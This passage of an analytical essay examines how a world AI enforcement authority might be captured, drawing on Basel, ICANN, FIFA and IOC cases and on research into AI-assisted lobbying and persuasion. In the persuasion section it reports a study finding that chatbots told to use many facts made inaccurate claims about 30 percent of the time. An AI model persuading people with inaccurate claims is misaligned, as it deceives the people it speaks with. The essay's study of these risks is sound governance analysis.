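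The price of .com names still has a cap because the US government kept a say in it. In 2018 the Commerce Department agreed to let Verisign, the company that runs .com, raise prices by up to 7 percent in most years, and in 2020 ICANN changed its own contract to match. Verisign also agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. Critics thought the money looked like payment for the price increases, while ICANN said it was not a price regulator.

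### Early access and friendly governments

At both Basel and ICANN, the public could comment only after the most important choice was already in the draft. Large banks had been arguing for their own risk models before the review began, and ICANN's staff had negotiated the .org contract with the registry before anyone else could comment. An AI authority that invited comments only on finished drafts would have the same problem, even if it read every comment carefully. It could instead publish the question before drafting an answer, and keep a public record of its meetings with developers from the start.

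Companies at Basel and Codex also worked through their own governments. This saves effort, because a company that has persuaded its government doesn't need to persuade the world body's staff. It is also harder to police, since a treaty can ban gifts from developers to inspectors but can hardly stop a government from listening to a developer. Working through governments was less useful at ICANN, where they only advise the board.

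Personal ties also appear in the Basel and ICANN cases, but they are the weakest part of the evidence because experts in a small field often know one another and change jobs within it. Only Haselmann and colleagues compared officials with such ties to officials without them.

### What can a single objector stop?

The Basel Committee decides unanimously, so every member has a veto. Haselmann and colleagues found that 11 of the 30 issues they studied ended in a weaker rule, a long delay or no rule at all. Their figures imply that this happened to all eight issues that divided the champions of different countries, but to only three of the other 22.

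The true number may be higher. They classify a new rule, on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold, as almost unchanged, even though in 2013 the committee let banks count more kinds of assets and gave them until 2019 to comply in full. But some changes probably corrected mistakes in the drafts. Goldbach notes that national companies can still succeed late in the process if they raise enough alarm at home, because agreement must be unanimous and a single government's objection can hold it up.

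Codex members have no veto. In 2012 they voted 69 to 67 to set limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The United States wanted the limits, while the European Union and China opposed them. Under the Basel Committee's rules, either side could have blocked the other. The vote didn't settle the dispute, since the European Union kept its ban on the drug.

Unanimity protects whatever rule is already in place. Most of the Basel proposals would have made the rules stricter, so the veto usually helped the banks. If an AI authority needed unanimity to grant an exemption, the same veto would protect the ban. But unanimity would be a poor way to set the thresholds, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from smaller training runs. If one government could stop the authority from lowering a threshold, that threshold would become weaker every year.

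### When did outsiders win?

Outsiders did best when they had an ally with money or legal power. Namecheap had a commercial reason to fight higher wholesale prices, and could afford a case that few owners of a single .org name would have brought. The opponents of the Ethos sale had California's attorney general on their side. Young's finding about conflict among businesses is consistent with this, since a company that disagrees with its rivals can supply the expertise and money that the public lacks.

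Public attention also helped, making Basel III much stricter than Basel II. Simple questions attract it more easily. Anyone can understand the sale of a charity's web registry to an investment firm, but very few people can judge a formula for weighting the risk of corporate loans. Many of an AI authority's decisions would be more like the formula, so they would attract less public attention.

Outsiders could not appeal to anyone above the illustrative authority. Its rulings would take effect directly, while the Basel Committee's standards need national laws. The American experience suggests that an industry can weaken a global rule when it is adopted nationally, so an enforcer that could skip that stage would be harder to undermine at home. But companies that now divide their efforts between the global body and national governments would have much more reason to concentrate on the authority,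 and a country that thought the authority had been captured could no longer protect itself by declining to adopt its rules.

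## Why did corruption last at FIFA and the International Olympic Committee?

FIFA, which governs football, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which owns the Olympic Games, come closest to being a world authority with nobody above it. Neither has a rival, so a national team that FIFA suspends has no other World Cup to enter. Both earn their money mostly from broadcasters and sponsors, so no government can withhold dues from them, as the US government has done to WADA, the anti-doping agency.

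FIFA and the International Olympic Committee are private associations under Swiss law, and for most of their history Switzerland largely left them alone. João Havelange, FIFA's president from 1974 to 1998, took at least 1.5 million francs from a marketing company in the 1990s, according to Swiss prosecutors' papers that became public in 2012. Taking a bribe in private business wasn't a crime in Switzerland at the time.

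### How to win votes without a bribe

FIFA's 211 member associations elect its president with one vote each, so a majority is 106 votes (Gestión, *FIFA declara candidatos a su presidencia a Infantino, Diallo y Tashima*, 2026). According to Brouard and Movileanu's *FIFA (Fédération Internationale de Football Association)* (2026), FIFA has more members than there are sovereign states because it admits places such as Scotland and Hong Kong.

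FIFA's leadership also distributes money to these voters. The associations and the six continental confederations have received $4.6 billion in development funding since Gianni Infantino became president in 2016 (Gallagher's *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* (2026)). FIFA now plans to pay each association $25 million for 2027–30, up from $8 million for the current four years (Liputan6's *Gianni Infantino Umumkan Rencana Dana FIFA Naik Jadi 25 Juta Dolar AS* (2026)). That is more than $5,000 per inhabitant for Montserrat, a Caribbean island with fewer than 5,000 people, and about 30 cents per inhabitant for Germany. The same payment probably wins far more loyalty from a small association than from a large one, and their votes count equally.

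This bargain goes back to 1974, when Havelange defeated the English incumbent, Stanley Rous, by promising African and Asian associations more World Cup places and more help. Those associations also had a good reason to reject Rous, who had tried to keep apartheid South Africa in FIFA. Havelange's successor, Sepp Blatter, introduced an annual grant of $250,000 for every association.

None of this requires a bribe. Even if every association gets the same amount and the ballot is secret, the money can help the incumbent, most likely because members fear a new president would pay them less. If a challenger eliminated $500 million of waste over four years and shared the savings equally, each association would gain about $2.4 million. An association that expected the challenger to cut its grant by $3 million would be better off keeping the wasteful president. Michels's party leaders survived because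 nobody else knew their job, but FIFA's presidents have also controlled income that their voters depend on.

The leadership can also give some favours selectively, such as committee seats, tournaments and perhaps leniency. The journalist Osasu Obayiuwana told New Lines Magazine, for *The Politics Behind Africa’s Support for Gianni Infantino*, that association presidents who oppose Infantino risk audits and ethics cases, while loyal ones will probably escape them. FIFA did not respond to the magazine's questions, but it has said elsewhere that every recipient undergoes a central audit each year. *Infantino launches re-election bid as FIFA governance pressure intensifies* (Brown, 2026) reports that FIFA's ethics committee banned the former heads of the Montserrat and Maldives associations for life in September 2026 for misusing funds. So FIFA does punish some theft, but two cases are too few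 to tell whether it treats supporters and opponents alike.

African associations, which have 54 votes, are central to this argument. Many can't pay for a national team and a league from their own income. Gerard Akindes, a sports researcher at Northwestern University in Qatar, told New Lines that FIFA's funding indirectly buys their loyalty. The Confederation of African Football rejects this, and its head of communications complained of a stereotype that Africans "cannot think for ourselves". He has a point, because a poor association that votes for whoever offers more money for football is doing what voters do everywhere. European associations have other income, so they can give more weight to governance.

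Redistributing money can be good for football and still be patronage, which is the use of an organisation's money or posts to keep the support of those who vote on its leaders. Patronage weakens supervision because the only people who can dismiss the president may lose money if they do.

### The arrests and the reforms

On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials at a Zurich hotel at the request of the US Department of Justice. American prosecutors eventually charged more than 50 people and companies from more than 20 countries, according to FairSquare's *Joint statement on FIFA misgovernance* (2025). The first indictment alleged more than $150 million in bribes and kickbacks over 24 years, mostly from marketing companies that wanted the rights to tournaments in the Americas.

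Two days after the arrests, FIFA's members re-elected Blatter by 133 votes to 73. American prosecutors had not charged him, but he had led FIFA for 17 years and seven officials were in custody. Four days later he announced that he would step down, under pressure from outside FIFA rather than from its members.

In February 2016 FIFA's members adopted reforms and elected Infantino president. The reforms limited presidents to three four-year terms, gave independent people more seats on oversight committees, and replaced the old executive committee with a larger Council that was supposed to set strategy and leave management to the staff. The Council later decided that Infantino's first, shortened term didn't count towards the limit, so he can stand again in 2027.

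Critics and FIFA disagree about whether its governance has improved. The campaign group FairSquare interviewed more than 100 people for *Substitute*, its October 2024 report. It concludes that governance has improved little or not at all, because the president and a critical mass of the associations still depend on each other through patronage. It says that FIFA effectively sacked Miguel Maduro, the head of its governance committee, in 2017, just after the committee had barred a Russian deputy prime minister from another term on the Council. In 2024 FIFA sharply increased the number of standing committees and let the confederations loosen or scrap their presidents' term limits. FairSquare also could not find any public collection of the audits that FIFA had promised in 2019.

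FIFA replies that it has turned a "toxic organisation" into a respected one. In a statement carried by Inside World Football's *10 years on* (2025), it cites a whistleblower helpline, new compliance and internal audit teams, independently audited bidding for tournaments, and a sevenfold increase in development spending. It also points to high scores from the Association of Summer Olympic International Federations and $201 million that the Department of Justice awarded to its charitable foundation.

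The new controls are real improvements, but the rest of the defence is weaker. FIFA belongs to the association that gave it the high scores. The $201 million was compensation for losses from past corruption, which is weak evidence of how well FIFA is run now. The sevenfold increase in development spending could equally be an increase in patronage.

In *(Mis)governing world football?*, Brett and Tomlinson (2025) take a position between the two. They find that the 2016 reforms strengthened the rules that let outsiders and members hold FIFA to account, but that its leaders can still "capture" the democratic process, exploit their monopoly over lucrative contracts and evade regulation. Their article is milder than FairSquare's 2025 statement, which both men signed and which calls FIFA "arguably more poorly governed" than ten years earlier. The article is more convincing than the statement because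 the reforms made secret payments riskier but left equal votes and centrally distributed money in place.

### The plan to sell a share of the World Cup

In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* and *The Times* revealed a plan by Infantino that the Council had not seen. He was planning to sell a 20 percent stake in a new company, FIFA Forward Enterprise, that would hold commercial rights to the World Cup and other competitions. The sale would have raised about $4.2 billion from investors led by Joshua Kushner, the brother of President Trump's son-in-law.

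Infantino offered each association up to $40 million if members supported the sale, according to fijivillage's *FIFA members offered US$40M to support controversial investment proposal* (2026). He made the offer openly to the people who would vote on the plan. Paying every association the full amount would have cost $8.4 billion, twice what the sale was supposed to raise, so FIFA would have needed other money too.

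The offer failed within days. allAfrica's *FIFA Executives Rally Behind Infantino Despite Commercial Plan Fiasco* (2026) reports that the European, Asian and North American confederations objected, and that UEFA, the European confederation, voted to boycott all FIFA competitions. Spain had just won the World Cup, and a tournament without European teams would be worth far less to an investor. Infantino abandoned the plan on 31 July. FIFA admitted mistakes but said that everyone had followed its rules, which may be true but would mean that the rules are seriously flawed.

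UEFA then began preparing a criminal complaint in Switzerland and asked American courts for documents. Martinez reports in *UEFA Prepares Criminal Complaint Against FIFA’s Gianni Infantino* that UEFA claims Infantino set the price without an auction or an independent valuation. The price valued the whole company at $21 billion. If it was really worth $30 billion, for example, the investors would have gained $1.8 billion at football's expense. Nobody has proved that the price was too low, and FIFA's lawyers call UEFA's filings a smear campaign.

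On 15 October Infantino apologised to the Council for mistakes in communication and consultation. He handed over no documents about the plan, and the head of the German association said there had been "no satisfactory answers" (Naharnet, 2026, *Infantino offers apology but 'no answers' at FIFA meeting*). At the same meeting, his proposal to raise each association's funding to $25 million moved forward (Barbeau, 2026, *Lors de la réunion de confrontation de la FIFA, Infantino s'excuse*). UEFA can hardly object to the principle, since it had asked for at least $10 million per association. The members are due to approve the financial plan at the March congress, where they will also elect the president (LAOLA1, 2026, *25 Mio. Dollar pro Verband! FIFA plant Milliarden-Ausschüttung*).

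Three candidates entered the race by the 18 November deadline. Infantino's opponents are Philippe Diallo, the UEFA-backed head of the French association, and Kohzo Tashima, a former head of the Japanese association. FIFA's electoral committee still has to approve all three. On 21 November Infantino announced the $25 million plan at the African confederation's congress in Abuja, where the confederation's president, Patrice Motsepe, pledged the support of all 54 associations.

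The Asian confederation, which had opposed the sale in July, endorsed Infantino in October, and South America largely supports him too, according to The Express Tribune's *Infantino faces challenge from France's Diallo, Japan's Tashima* (2026). Africa, Asia and South America have 110 votes in total, four more than a majority requires. But an endorsement doesn't bind individual associations, as the candidacy of Japan's Tashima shows, so the vote in Rabat on 18 March 2027 could be close. If Infantino wins, it will suggest that European pressure can stop one of his plans but can't easily remove him.

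Another dispute, during the 2026 World Cup, resembled an exemption. FIFA suspended the American striker Folarin Balogun's red-card ban after President Trump phoned Infantino. Far less was at stake than with an AI licence, but Stone would expect a powerful state to use this kind of informal influence.

### What happened after Salt Lake City

The IOC has about 100 members, who choose new members themselves. A city that wanted the Games had to win over a small number of individuals, because the IOC has no equivalent of FIFA's 211 national votes.

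Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Games to Nagano by four votes. For the city's next bid, the organisers spent about $1 million on cash, medical treatment, university fees and other benefits for IOC members and their relatives. In 1995 they easily won the 2002 Games. In November 1998 a local television station reported on a leaked letter about payments for the education of an African member's daughter. The next month Marc Hodler, a senior Swiss member of the IOC, told journalists that agents were selling votes.

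Four members resigned, and in March 1999 the IOC expelled six more. It also held a vote of confidence in its president, Juan Antonio Samaranch, who won by 86 votes to 2. American prosecutors charged two leaders of the bid, but a judge acquitted them in 2003.

The IOC changed its rules in 1999, after American legislators held hearings and a major sponsor publicly criticised it. It stopped members from visiting bidding cities, set up an ethics commission, and made new members seek re-election every eight years. These changes made it harder to offer gifts, but hosting was still valuable and a few votes could still decide who hosted. In 2019 a former governor of Rio de Janeiro testified that he had arranged $2 million in bribes to win the 2016 Games. A court convicted the head of Brazil's Olympic committee, who denied wrongdoing, and an appeals court later annulled the conviction.

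Since 2019, the IOC's executive board has chosen a preferred city after private talks, and the members usually vote yes or no on that city alone. Brisbane won the 2032 Games this way by 72 votes to 5. Saudi Arabia made the only bid for the 2034 World Cup, and FIFA's members approved it by acclamation. FairSquare accuses FIFA of bending its rules to produce that result.

Having a single candidate avoids the expensive contest that Tullock described and removes most of the reason to bribe ordinary members. But lobbyists can then concentrate on the few people who choose the candidate. An AI authority that replaced competing applications for exemptions with private talks would have the same benefit and the same risk.

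### Who could expose a corrupt enforcer?

Elections by the members removed neither Samaranch nor Blatter, even at the height of a scandal. Outsiders did most of the work, and some of them would have much less power over a world enforcement authority:

| Outsider | What they did in sport | Likely power over the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Exposed the Salt Lake City payments and the 2026 sale | Moderate, because secrecy laws might cover inspections |
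| Prosecutors | Charged more than 50 defendants over football | Low if the treaty gives officials immunity |
| Sponsors | Called for Blatter to leave in October 2015 | None |
| Legislators | Held hearings on the IOC and threatened its American income | High in the largest states, low elsewhere |
| Indispensable members | Stopped the 2026 sale by threatening a boycott | Very high for the United States and China |

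The loss of prosecutors would matter most. The United States could charge football officials because much of the bribe money had passed through American banks and some of the defendants lived there. Chuck Blazer, an American member of FIFA's executive committee who had failed to pay his taxes, also agreed to secretly record his colleagues for investigators. Treaties usually protect international officials from national courts, at least for their official acts. Without that protection, a government could arrest an inspector for finding something embarrassing. But the founders could let an independent panel waive immunity in bribery cases, so that a corrupt director couldn't rely on friends on the board for protection.

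Prosecutors also depend on governments, whose priorities change. In 2025 FIFA boasted that the US attorney general and the director of the FBI had visited its Miami offices to work with it "as a highly respected partner". A monopoly can also use what it awards as leverage against investigators. When the IOC awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in 2024, it added a clause that let it withdraw the Games if the United States undermined WADA. Utah's leaders also agreed to lobby against a federal investigation into how WADA had handled the Chinese swimmers' tests. An AI authority could put similar pressure on a country by delaying its companies' licences.

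UEFA's boycott threat was the fastest check, and it stopped Infantino because FIFA needed European teams. A world enforcement authority would similarly need the United States and China, so either government could stop a bad director. Either could use the same leverage just as easily against a good director, which is why powerful states are likely to capture the authority.

Almost every outsider needed help from an insider, whether Hodler, Blazer or whoever leaked the letter and the plan for the sale. Protecting staff who report wrongdoing would therefore help the authority more than most formal checks. The authority would have to let them take evidence to somebody the director couldn't dismiss.

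### Prizes and punishments

The comparison with FIFA is weakest on money, because FIFA's patronage depends on a large surplus and an inspectorate that spent its income on inspections would have little to give away. But some governments might refuse to sign an AI treaty unless it gave them a share of the profits from AI. If the director controlled those payments, the authority would be much more like FIFA, which has kept its members loyal by giving each about $2 million a year. The treaty could reduce this danger by setting the payments with a fixed formula that the director couldn't change, and by having the money bypass the authority.

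Governments would also watch an AI authority more closely than they watch FIFA, because the authority could close their data centres. Most governments have been content to let FIFA run itself, and FIFA discourages interference by threatening to suspend national teams.

On the other hand, nobody has to bid for the Olympics or the World Cup. So many cities withdrew their bids for the 2022 Winter Games that only Beijing and Almaty were left, and the IOC had to make its terms more attractive. An AI developer couldn't withdraw from a ban in the same way. Officials who award prizes can sell favours, but officials who control force can also demand payment for leaving someone alone, as McChesney and Holcombe warned. A captured FIFA might send the World Cup to the wrong country, while a captured AI authority might shut down a company's data centre on a competitor's orders.

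## Does AI make influence cheaper, and for whom?

Lobbyists, lawyers and campaigners did almost all the work of influence in the cases so far, and their time is expensive. AI can now do part of that work for very little money. An early paper, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), described AI as helping lobbyists with only a small portion of their daily tasks at first. Current models can do much more:

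| Task | What AI now does cheaply | What still takes money or contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking rules | Reads every published draft and flags the clauses that affect a client | Hearing about a rule before anyone publishes it |
| Drafting submissions | Writes a long technical comment in minutes | Test results that nobody else has |
| Targeting officials | Summarises each official's speeches, votes and career | Getting a meeting |
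| Persuading the public | Argues with each person individually | Getting people to listen |
| Imitating grassroots support | Writes thousands of letters that all differ | Real names, and people who will confirm that they agreed |

Much of this table is judgement, because researchers have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than the other four tasks.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by about 9 points on average. In a follow-up with one model a month later, about 40 percent of the change remained.

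Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive; the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points. Tuning a model specifically to persuade could achieve more. It raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to each person added less than half a point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts worked best, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

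Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. In a test with real money, people who chatted with AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who chatted with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

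Most of the change in opinion had worn off five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This decline might not matter to a developer that needed public support for a single licence decision, but one that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 participants. A conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support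 the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

These trials measured real changes in opinion or behaviour, but they used paid participants and none tested officials. In the trial with the debaters, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. That is weak evidence about how a trained examiner would react.

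### Cheap arguments, expensive attention

Outside a paid survey, anyone who wants to persuade people with a chatbot must first get them to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting Americans to chat, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the chatbot.

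One study estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary advertising. Its assumptions strongly favour the chatbot, because they give an advertisement only 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life but let a chatbot keep all of its effect. When 12 experts were asked about advertisements for the study, their median answer was 14 percent. With that figure, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

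In the 2025 experiments, people who chatted with an AI changed their minds about as much as a separate group who watched a campaign advertisement. Newer chatbots have done better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But better arguments don't make it cheaper to find an audience.

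Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The increase looks so large partly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. These figures measure only activity. The $187 million paid for showing the ads, not making them, so it doesn't reveal how much AI saved or whether anyone changed their vote.

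### Letters that nobody wrote

Faking public support was already cheap before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. Fortune (2021) reports that nearly 18 million were fake, citing an investigation by New York's attorney general. A broadband industry group that backed the repeal spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old who opposed it submitted 7.7 million.

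AI therefore had little cost left to cut, but it makes fakes harder to spot because every letter can be different. In 2020 researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, and an early language model wrote half of them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites the experiment as a sign that legislators can't tell AI-written emails from human ones. But the researchers compared how legislators responded to the emails and did not test whether any votes changed.

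The best-documented recent case is from Southern California. In June 2025, the regional air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate the emails.

This case is weaker evidence than the headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* suggests. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it there. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied, three of whom knew nothing about the letters. The board was also under other pressure,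 including a federal prosecutor's threat of a legal challenge. The margin was two votes, so the emails may well have affected the outcome, but nobody can show that they did.

It is also unclear how common AI-written comments are. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a Technology Policy Institute article written by Anthropic's AI model Claude, reports that detection software found very few in two recent FCC proceedings, one of which drew only 61 comments. Similar software flagged about 30 percent of several hundred comments to the US Department of Education. Neither result shows how many comments were fake, because detectors make mistakes and many people use AI to express their own opinions.

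### What happens when lobbying gets cheaper?

In Tullock's contest, a company's chance of winning depends on its share of all the lobbying. If AI halved the cost of lobbying for all five companies competing for the $10 billion exemption, each would gain by lobbying more, and would do so until it spent as much as before. Total spending would stay at $8 billion, and each company would still have a one-in-five chance. The main difference would be that the authority's examiners had twice as many submissions to deal with.

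The result changes if only one company's costs fall. Suppose two companies value the exemption equally, and a given amount of lobbying costs company A c_A and company B c_B. A's chance of winning is then

c_B / (c_A + c_B)

| A's costs compared with B's | A's chance of winning | Total spending on a $10 billion exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 percent | $5 billion |
| Half | 67 percent | $4.4 billion |
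| A tenth | 91 percent | $1.7 billion |

As with unequal stakes, total spending falls as A's advantage grows, so a drop in declared lobbying could mean that one company has gained a large advantage.

Frontier developers are the most likely to have such an advantage, because each can use its newest model before anyone else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that AI suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign group that used a developer's model to oppose that developer's licence would be relying on its opponent.

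The small model that matched GPT-4o is evidence against this worry, because it suggests that persuading the public doesn't require the best model. But the researchers tuned it on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured changes in opinion, and few campaign groups could afford to collect that much data. I expect the quality of the model to matter more for technical arguments about safety, where a weaker model might miss a flaw.

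### Would cheap analysis help the public most?

One hopeful argument is that AI should help groups with diffuse interests more than it helps companies. A large developer already employs people to read every draft rule, so AI saves it some salaries. A charity with two employees could not read the drafts at all. Wagner found that groups like this drop out when the technical detail overwhelms them, and AI might let them stay in.

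*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) offers some support for this. Fan and Yao broke 29 proposed EPA rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and limits, and checked which ones changed before the rules became final. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 52 percent of the others. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference. AI is good at finding the obligations that matter, and Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises at this earlier stage, in who can find and contest them.

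However, the link between comments and revisions was not statistically significant within individual rulemakings, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. In a study of 854 federal rules described by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the times agencies cited comments, they made no change to the rule. According to a regulation scholar in Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023), agencies mainly want new information from comments. AI can help a charity analyse what a developer has published, but only the developer would have the unpublished test results. In one survey experiment, people at every level of education got higher ratings from reviewers when they used AI to write comments, but they didn't report understanding the policy any better.

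Officials may also stop trusting mass comments. Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated ones, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which agencies would use AI to group similar comments and count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as technical evidence. That seems sensible and would make flooding agencies with comments less effective. But if fakes lead officials to ignore all letters, the public will lose one of its few means of influence, while companies will still be able to meet with officials. The director of a world authority would need no votes from the public, so fake letters would probably go to national governments instead.

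Free riding would remain even if analysis cost nothing. In the simple model of group lobbying, a public whose members each lose $5 has about a one-in-two-billion chance of defeating the $10 billion exemption. If AI cut the public's lobbying costs to a thousandth of their current level and left the developer's unchanged, that chance would rise to about one in two million.

That calculation assumes everyone is selfish, so it understates what AI could do for people who already care about an issue. The petition experiments suggest that AI can get existing supporters to sign, though signing takes much less commitment than paying dues for years. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that sends a resident's objection to every housing project under review. The service helps people who already oppose new housing, but not those who don't yet know they would live in it.

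Groups that have already overcome free riding but have little money, such as small charities and the governments of small countries, have the most to gain from AI. A board member from a country with no AI industry could have a model check a 40,000-page safety case before a vote, instead of relying on the staff's summary or a larger country's advice. This would require the authority to give every board member the full file and a model that the applicant had not built.

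## Would many rival factions protect everyone, including people who cannot organise?

A small country that can check a safety case for itself is one more obstacle to anyone trying to capture the authority. According to an old argument in political theory, such obstacles are the best protection, because no group can dominate when enough others oppose it. If that is right, a world authority should be harder to capture than a national regulator, since the world has more rival groups than any one country.

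### Madison's case for size

James Madison made the classic version of the argument in *The Federalist 10*, a 1787 newspaper essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, whose shared passion or interest sets it against other people's rights or the community's lasting good. He thought a government could get rid of factions only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so he looked for ways to limit the damage they do.

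Madison feared a majority that used its votes to oppress everyone else. Minority factions didn't worry him much, because the majority could vote them down. A small society has few interests, so the same people often form the majority, and they live close enough to plan together. A large republic has more factions. With three equal factions, any two make a majority, but with 30, it takes 16. Madison thought that even when most people in a large republic share a bad motive, they will find it harder "to discover their own strength" and act together. People planning something dishonest also trust each other less as the number who must agree grows.

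He added that a large republic has more good candidates for each seat, and that bribery and trickery work less well on a large electorate. But he admitted that representatives with too many voters know too little about local circumstances.

This reasoning does apply to one danger for a world authority. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and their governments might use their votes to take the profits of the few that do. They would have to agree with one another, which Madison would expect to be difficult. It is possible, though, since FIFA's presidents have held together majorities of very different countries by paying all of them.

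Madison's argument helps much less against capture, where the threat usually comes from a minority. He assumed that the majority would notice what a small faction wanted and turn out to vote against it, but Olson thought they would not. The same difficulty of acting together that stops a large group from oppressing people also stops it from defending itself.

### Few players and many bystanders

A world authority would cover billions more people than a national one, but only a handful more frontier developers and chipmakers. Five developers can reach an understanding through 10 two-way conversations, while 193 governments would need 18,528. Most of the extra difficulty of organising at world scale would therefore fall on the people the authority should protect.

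A world authority would still gain something from its size, because the American and Chinese sides would each watch for favours to the other. Madison hoped for this kind of rivalry, but with only two main rivals, the two sides could easily make a deal with each other.

Suppose the United States and China each want an exemption. Each exemption is worth $10 billion to the country that gets it, but costs the other country $6 billion and the rest of the world $6 billion. Neither exemption passes if each government opposes the other's request, but if they support each other, both countries come out $4 billion ahead and the rest of the world loses $12 billion. The world as a whole is $4 billion poorer, even though the two fiercest rivals on the board both voted for the exemptions. Political scientists call this kind of vote trading logrolling.

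Rivals also have a common interest in keeping out newcomers. Five developers might disagree about every threshold but all support a rule that limits licences to companies with their own data centres. The companies this rule would hurt most may not exist yet, so they can't object.

### Becker and the cost of waste

The economist Gary Becker was more hopeful about competition between groups. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models a contest between people who want subsidies and the taxpayers who would pay for them. Taxes and subsidies usually have a deadweight cost, a loss to the economy beyond the money that changes hands. When this cost is higher, taxpayers fight harder and the people seeking the subsidy are discouraged, so wasteful favours should be less likely to succeed than less wasteful ones. Policies that make society richer should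 have an advantage, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Becker thought this could explain why governments both correct market failures and favour the powerful.

Tullock's lottery contest, a simpler model than Becker's, gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose a developer wants an exemption worth $10 billion, and the public can spend money to oppose it. The first column of results assumes that the public is as good at lobbying as the developer. The second assumes that free riding and organising costs make each dollar the public has at stake count only a hundredth as much as the developer's.

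| Public's loss from the exemption | Developer's chance if the public organises equally well | Developer's chance if the public is 1 percent as effective |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50 percent | 99 percent |
| $40 billion | 20 percent | 96 percent |
| $100 billion | 9 percent | 91 percent |

Competition between factions discourages waste, but this has little effect when the losing side cannot organise. Becker's theory allows for this because the outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces political pressure. The theory therefore supports optimism about rivalry only where the losing side can organise.

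It also has a worrying implication. Harming people who can exert no pressure doesn't change anyone's chances, so groups that compete hard with each other would have a reason to settle their disputes in ways that harm those people.

### Would larger groups behave better?

Perhaps the number of groups matters less than how much of society each one covers. Olson argued this in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) and illustrated it with an example in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* (1986). A group that receives 1 percent of national income also bears about 1 percent of any national loss, so it gains from winning a favour unless the country loses at least a hundred times as much as the group wins. A group that receives half of national income gains only if the country loses less than twice as much as the group wins. Olson called groups of the second kind "encompassing". They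 still seek favours, but they have a strong reason to choose ones that do little damage.

In general, a group with a share s of total income gains from a favour worth G, which costs society L overall, as long as

L / G < 1 / s

The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so by this rule it would accept harm to the world of up to four times its own gain. The United States and China acting together would accept up to about two and a half times their joint gain. A country with 0.01 percent of world output would accept up to 10,000 times its gain. This suggests that the two governments with the most leverage over the authority would also have more reason for restraint than most of the board.

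The comparison looks worse when people lose their lives instead of income. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that cared only about American lives might accept a risk that killed nearly 25 people worldwide for each American life it saved.

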